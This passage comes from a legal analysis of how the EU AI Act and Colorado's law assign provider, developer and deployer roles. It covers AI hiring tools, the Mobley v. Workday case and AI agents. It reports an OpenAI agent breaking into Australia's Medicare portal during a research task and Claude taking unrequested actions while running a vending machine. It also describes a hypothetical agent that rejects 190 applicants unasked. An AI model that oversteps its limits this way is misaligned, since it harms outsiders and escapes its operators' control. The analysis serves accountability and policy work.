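In the hiring example, the software firm is in Workday's position. The lab's position is uncertain because none of these rulings concerns a company that supplies a model to the vendor. The closest the case has come to this question is a dispute over a feature called Workday Assessment Connector. Mobley alleges that the feature learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. Workday told the court that the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this. Judge Lin has not yet decided who would be responsible if Workday is right.

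The lab's model does far more than a spreadsheet or an email service, since it reads the CVs and produces the ranking. But a company is an agent only if someone delegates a function to it, which gives the lab a good defence. The employer delegated screening to the software firm, which rented a model that the lab offers for almost any purpose. An applicant could argue that the firm passed the function on to the lab, and that the laws cover "any agent". She would probably have to show that the lab had agreed to do this work for employers. A contract to supply the model for recruitment would help her, and would also make the lab a developer under Colorado's law. So although the functional test ignores intended use in principle, the lab's intentions may still matter when it supplies the employer through another company.

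An employer that pastes CVs into the lab's own chat assistant delegates the screening more directly. If the lab's terms forbid this, the lab can argue that it never accepted the task. A court that looks at function might give that ban less weight than Article 25 of the EU Act does, especially if the lab knew that customers ignored it. Without that knowledge, it would also be hard to hold the lab liable as an accomplice. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's original claim that Workday had aided and abetted its customers' discrimination, partly because Mobley hadn't alleged that Workday knew of any such discrimination.

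### Whether vendors would answer for their customers' choices

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It points out that each customer decides whether to turn on the AI features and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, agreed that the employer is "ultimately in charge" and urged other vendors to support Workday in court. On this view, the agency theory makes a company liable for decisions it could neither see nor prevent.

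The theory is narrower than this objection suggests, because it excludes screening by criteria that the employer alone selected. In June, Judge Lin held that under California law Workday is responsible for its own part in hiring, but not for its customers' violations. She relied on a phrase, quoted by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, that makes an agent liable for its "own engagement" in regulated activities. The theory adds a defendant, but employers remain liable under federal law for discriminatory hiring.

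Workday had told state legislators that developers lack insight into customers' data, but it acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score an applicant received. Its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data without a court order, though customers could agree to relax that limit.

The objection is strongest when a tool learns from an employer's own past decisions. Suppose a company has always hired people in their twenties, and the software learns to prefer them. The employer supplied that preference, perhaps without knowing it, and the vendor built the product that turns it into scores. Judge Lin could treat this as the employer's criterion, like the birthdates in the spreadsheet, or as the vendor's recommendation. In 2025 she left open how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences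 rather than Workday's algorithms. If the answer varies by employer, Workday will have a better case for making applicants sue separately, which few of them could afford.

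## AI agents: who holds which role when the system acts on its own

The Mobley case concerns software that scores applicants and leaves the next step to a recruiter or a fixed rule. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, which it chooses itself and carries out through other software. The EU AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this as deliberate, since the Act regulates systems by function rather than design, and an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", although the Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary".

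The Act applies to agents, but it is less clear which company holds which role. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Staes-Polet describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. The Act regulates the model and the finished agent in separate chapters, and different companies may supply them.

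### The hiring example with an agent

Suppose the software firm in the hiring example replaces its ranking tool with a recruiting agent. The firm still rents the lab's model. An employer tells the agent to find five good candidates for a warehouse supervisor's job by Friday. The agent writes the advertisement, searches the web for suitable people and ranks the CVs. It starts one helper agent to chat with applicants and finds another, run by a different company, to check references. It also buys reports from a background-check company, books the interviews and sends the rejections.

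| Company | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that supplies the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Arguably a developer, usually without duties |
| Software firm that builds the agent | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer |
| Employer that sets the goal | Deployer | Deployer |
| Background-check company that scores people with AI | Provider of its own high-risk system | Developer |
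| Background-check company that only looks up records | No role, but must have a written agreement with the software firm | Arguable |
| Search engine that the agent consults | Unclear | Probably none |
| Company whose agent checks the references | Provider, but perhaps not of a high-risk system | Depends on how it sells the agent and what it knows |

The first three rows are much the same as before. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists a simpler recruitment agent among its common types and classes it as high-risk. That agent screens and ranks CVs, chats with applicants, schedules interviews and drafts rejections. One difference is that a lab may take on the heavier duties because its model works well in agents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it as posing systemic risk.

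The software firm can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among small agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system. The agent that chats with applicants is part of that system even if it would be exempt on its own. A booking function could stay outside the system if it is separable and contributes nothing to the assessment. Adding a human reviewer does not change whether recruitment is a listed use.

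The employer's role is clear, but its work is harder with an agent than with a tool that produces a ranked list, which a recruiter can read. An agent may take several hundred steps overnight, and under Colorado's August draft rules the employer would have to explain how those steps influenced the decision.

The roles are least clear when an agent calls on another company's system. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Canadian research institute Mila, distinguishes agents that one provider coordinates from agents that interact across company boundaries, and concentrates on the second kind. The reference checker is one of these. The software firm's product called it on the employer's behalf, so the employer is probably its deployer. But a deployer must use a system "under its authority", and the employer has little real authority over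 a system it doesn't know it is using.

### Products without a single purpose

The recruiting agent has an obvious purpose, but many companies sell agents that can operate any mailbox, browser or spreadsheet, and their makers can't predict what customers will ask for. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, such a maker can either exclude regulated uses, both in its contracts and technically, or build the product to the strictest standard that any foreseeable use would require. A technical exclusion might stop the agent from connecting to the databases where employers keep job applications.

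The European Commission's draft guidelines set a strict test for exclusions, which would make this choice hard to avoid. DLA Piper (2026) reads the test as a presumption that broadly marketed products have a high-risk purpose, and notes that many makers of general-purpose products explicitly advertise them for human resources and recruitment.

For agents, the draft improves on a rule that accepts any disclaimer, because the maker decides which tools its product can reach and can enforce a ban by blocking access. But the draft could also cover too much. A maker that excluded no uses of its general office agent would have to meet the rules for hiring, lending and education, even if nearly all its customers used the agent to arrange meetings. Most makers would presumably write careful exclusions instead, and their customers would then need to stay within them.

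### Uses that nobody chose

Suppose a manager has a general office agent whose maker has properly ruled out its use for recruitment. She tells the agent to clear her inbox, which contains 200 job applications. Although nobody decided to use AI for recruitment, the agent compares the applications with the vacancy, forwards ten and sends rejections to the other 190.

Agents do take steps that nobody requested. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost. It also offered to deliver products in person and, when staff told it that it was a computer program, tried to contact the company's security team. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it gave away a games console. The losses were small, but a lawyer who had read only the instructions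 to stock the machine and make a profit would not have predicted them.

Article 25 of the EU Act makes a company the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An authority could argue that the manager's employer did this by giving the agent a mailbox full of applications. The employer could reply that it gave an ordinary instruction and that only the agent changed the use. If that reply succeeds, nobody has high-risk duties towards the 190 applicants, since the maker excluded recruitment and an agent cannot hold a legal role. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the general problem that an agent's risks can grow when it enters a new setting, while the duties stay tied to the purpose its provider defined in advance.

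Colorado's law covers this case better because it depends on whether someone uses a product to materially influence a consequential decision. The employer would probably be a deployer, regardless of its intent. The law's exemption for chat tools covers technology that informs people, answers questions or generates content, so it probably wouldn't apply to this agent, which carried out decisions. But the employer could hardly have warned applicants beforehand, since it only discovered the use on Monday.

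### Changes that no company made

An agent can start to behave differently even if its maker hasn't changed it. The lab that supplies the underlying model may replace it, or a website the agent uses may return different data. Many agents also keep notes and consult them in later tasks. If a recruiter turns down several people with gaps in their work history, the recruiting agent may record that as a preference and stop proposing such candidates.

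The legal question is whether the agent has undergone a substantial modification, which depends partly on what its provider planned for. The Commission's one-third test for modified models doesn't help answer it, because writing notes takes no training computation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main difficulties with agents. If the software firm planned for its agent to learn from recruiters, the change falls within the firm's assessment, and the firm should have tested for this kind of bias. Otherwise, the change may be a substantial modification, though no company made it deliberately. It would be harsh to make the employer a provider because its recruiter rejected some candidates.

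The paper concludes that high-risk agents "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act" if nobody can trace changes in their behaviour. The firm would have to log or limit what its agent learns, or test the agent again. If it could do none of these, it could not lawfully sell the agent for hiring once the high-risk rules apply. This burden is reasonable because the firm decided to give the agent a memory and is the only company in the chain that can inspect all of it.

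Tracing a failure afterwards can be just as hard. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that harm from an agent may result from a combination of the model, the tools and the settings, and that the records are often spread across several companies. The causal link may then be hard to establish, because each company could honestly report that its own part worked.

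### People who run agents for themselves

The EU definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The exclusion made little difference when consumers mostly asked chatbots to draft letters, but an agent lets a household do things that used to require a business. Two parents could tell an agent to advertise for a childminder, interview the applicants by chat and pick one. If this counts as a personal activity, the parents are not deployers and have no duty to tell applicants about the agent. The 2024 Colorado Act would probably have excluded them too, because it limited deployers to people doing business in the state.

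The EU Act's exclusion for personal use is also oddly placed. It appears in the definition of a deployer, but Article 25 can make any "other third party" a provider by changing a system's purpose. Read literally, parents who turn a general assistant into a recruitment system could avoid being deployers but still become providers, with heavier duties that include technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A court would probably avoid that result, and an authority seems unlikely to pursue a family over it.

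Job applicants can run agents too. If an applicant's agent negotiates with the employer's recruiting agent, the two might settle on terms that neither the applicant nor the employer would have accepted, even though no single message was harmful. Gardhouse and Oueslati write in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such risks. The code gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on whether model makers have any responsibility for them.

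### Whether contracts can fill the gaps

Some of these problems may need better information rather than new roles. Schnurr (2026) argues this in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series, although CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. Schnurr keeps the provider of the high-risk system responsible and considers how it can get the information it needs from its suppliers. One of his scenarios is an agent that a company uses to analyse job applications.

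Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier. Schnurr compares a method in which the provider makes an agreement with every company whose product ends up in the system with one in which it deals only with its direct suppliers, which collect what they need from their own suppliers. Suppose the software firm has four direct suppliers and each of those has three more. The firm would have to negotiate 16 agreements under the first method, some with companies it cannot identify. Under the second it would negotiate four, and the other twelve relationships already exist.

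Schnurr prefers the second method, partly because a firm often has no contract with the lab, for example when it rents the lab's model through a cloud company. He concedes that Article 25(4) largely does not address agreements further up the chain, and asks the Commission for guidance on them.

He would also require a supplier to cooperate only if it had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The supplier could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, but the exclusion would not protect it if it had marketed its product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider could demand about it.

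These limits prevent the absurd result of a search engine becoming subject to hiring law because someone's agent used it. They also exempt the companies that the software firm knows least about. The maker of the reference-checking agent has no contract with the firm and owes it no information, so if that agent invents a dismissal for misconduct, the firm would have to answer for an error it can neither explain nor correct. Schnurr's approach therefore works best if the firm lets its agent call only services the firm has an agreement with. This is technically possible but removes some of the freedom that makes agents useful.

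Contracts also leave a small firm with little power over a large lab. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that voluntary contract terms from the AI Office would produce the information and cooperation that agents require. Even a full exchange of documents might not be enough, because a lab can't describe risks that appear only when someone combines its model with particular tools.

The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 are the obvious place to settle how far suppliers' duties extend. Schnurr's recommendations are precise enough to compare with the guidelines' wording, although his paper alone could not show who had persuaded the Commission.

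### Proposals for new duties

Gardhouse and colleagues consider toolmakers perhaps the hardest part of the problem. These companies often provide neither a model nor an AI system, so they have no role under the Act, even when their tools determine what an agent can do. The authors want companies further down the chain to have the technical means to monitor an agent and override it. They also suggest that the AI Office, or another central body, should pool the information it already collects, because no single company can see how agents from several makers interact.

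They also discuss the more radical change of attaching duties to the developer rather than to a particular product, as California and New York do. This avoids having to predict what an agent will do. But those laws apply mainly to large developers, and a small company can build a dangerous agent on someone else's model.

The Future Society's 2025 report stays closer to the existing Act. It links measures for governing agents to the Act's articles and assigns them to companies along the chain. As quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the report warns that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

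*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that ordinary software outside the model control an agent's permissions, so that the model cannot reason its way past a limit. An email agent might be allowed to read messages but not send or delete them. That setting would have stopped the office agent from rejecting 190 people, without anyone first having to decide whether clearing an inbox was recruitment. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* similarly advises developers to list an agent's actions and access, and to keep records that show, for instance, which policy allowed a refund and who could have stopped it.

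A legislature could build on this by making whoever grants a permission responsible for how the agent uses it. Someone would then be responsible even when no one had chosen the use. The main danger is that makers would ask customers to approve every permission at installation. Most customers would click "allow", which would shift responsibility to the people who understand the agent least.

### The Medicare breach

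In the examples so far, the lab supplied a model to someone else. A lab can also run agents itself, and those agents can harm people who have no connection to it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Officials said the break-in happened during a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026).

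The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

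OpenAI may not have caused all of the delay before the public heard about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

OpenAI's role depends partly on who set the research task. If a customer did, OpenAI supplied the agent and the customer used it, so the usual two roles fit. If OpenAI set the task, one company built the model, ran the agent and chose its goal. OpenAI would then clearly be responsible in the ordinary sense, but the definitions in AI laws still give very different answers. The table assumes that OpenAI set the task and that each law applied to the portal, although the portal actually belonged to a government that these laws don't cover.

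| What the definition depends on | OpenAI's role | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a model or system (EU provider) | Provider of any model it has released in the EU; disputed for a model it uses only internally | If the model poses systemic risk, a report to the AI Office, provided that the breach counts as a serious incident |
| Using a system for work (EU deployer) | Deployer | No high-risk duties, because health research is not in itself a listed use |
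| Influencing a decision about a person (Colorado) | None | Nothing |
| Training computation and revenue (California) | Large frontier developer | A plan for the risks of internal use, but probably no incident report |
| An unintended action against an outsider (SAFE AI Act, a draft) | Developer | Liability to the portal's owner |

The entries on incident reports are uncertain because both laws set a high threshold for reporting. The EU Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Opening some statistical files may not qualify. In California, a lab must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, which did not happen here.

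None of the three enacted laws in the table would have made OpenAI tell the Australian government. Labs report incidents to their regulators, not to the owner of the system an agent has entered. Data breach laws generally don't fill this gap, because they place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. A duty to warn the victim promptly would be simple to write. It could apply to any company that discovers an agent it runs has entered someone else's system, with no need to classify the company as a provider, developer or deployer.

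### Models that never leave the lab

The first row of the table is disputed because the EU Act can be read either way on whether its duties on model makers apply while a lab uses a model only internally. California's law avoids this problem because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training.

The argument against coverage begins with the definition of a provider, which requires a company to place its model on the market. That means supplying it to others in the EU, which a lab that keeps its model to itself does not do. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. Under one of its recitals, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

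The same recital can also be used to argue for coverage. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market when its maker builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include a company's own use in the EU. The exemption for internal processes also excludes those that are essential to a service for others, and this may well describe the work of a lab's agents if they write the code for its commercial products.

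Gardhouse and colleagues describe duties that start before release, which gives some support to the view that the law covers a model its maker will never sell. A lab must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. Under the code of practice, risk assessments also inform decisions about whether to continue developing a model. Opponents of this view can answer that these duties assume the lab intends to release the model. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't create duties, so the case for covering such a model is weaker than the case for covering one that is months from release.

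The AI Act counts "own use" only in the EU, and the leading American labs do much of their internal work elsewhere. The Act can also apply to companies abroad when people use a system's output in the EU, but it is doubtful whether an agent's intrusion into a European server is an output that anybody there "uses".

If the agent in the Medicare case ran on a model that OpenAI had already released in the EU, this dispute would not affect OpenAI's status as that model's provider. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could describe the task as internal research, but that would be hard to defend after the agent had opened another organisation's files. The exemption for research and testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such tests as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody has suggested that breaking into the portal was the purpose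 of this test.
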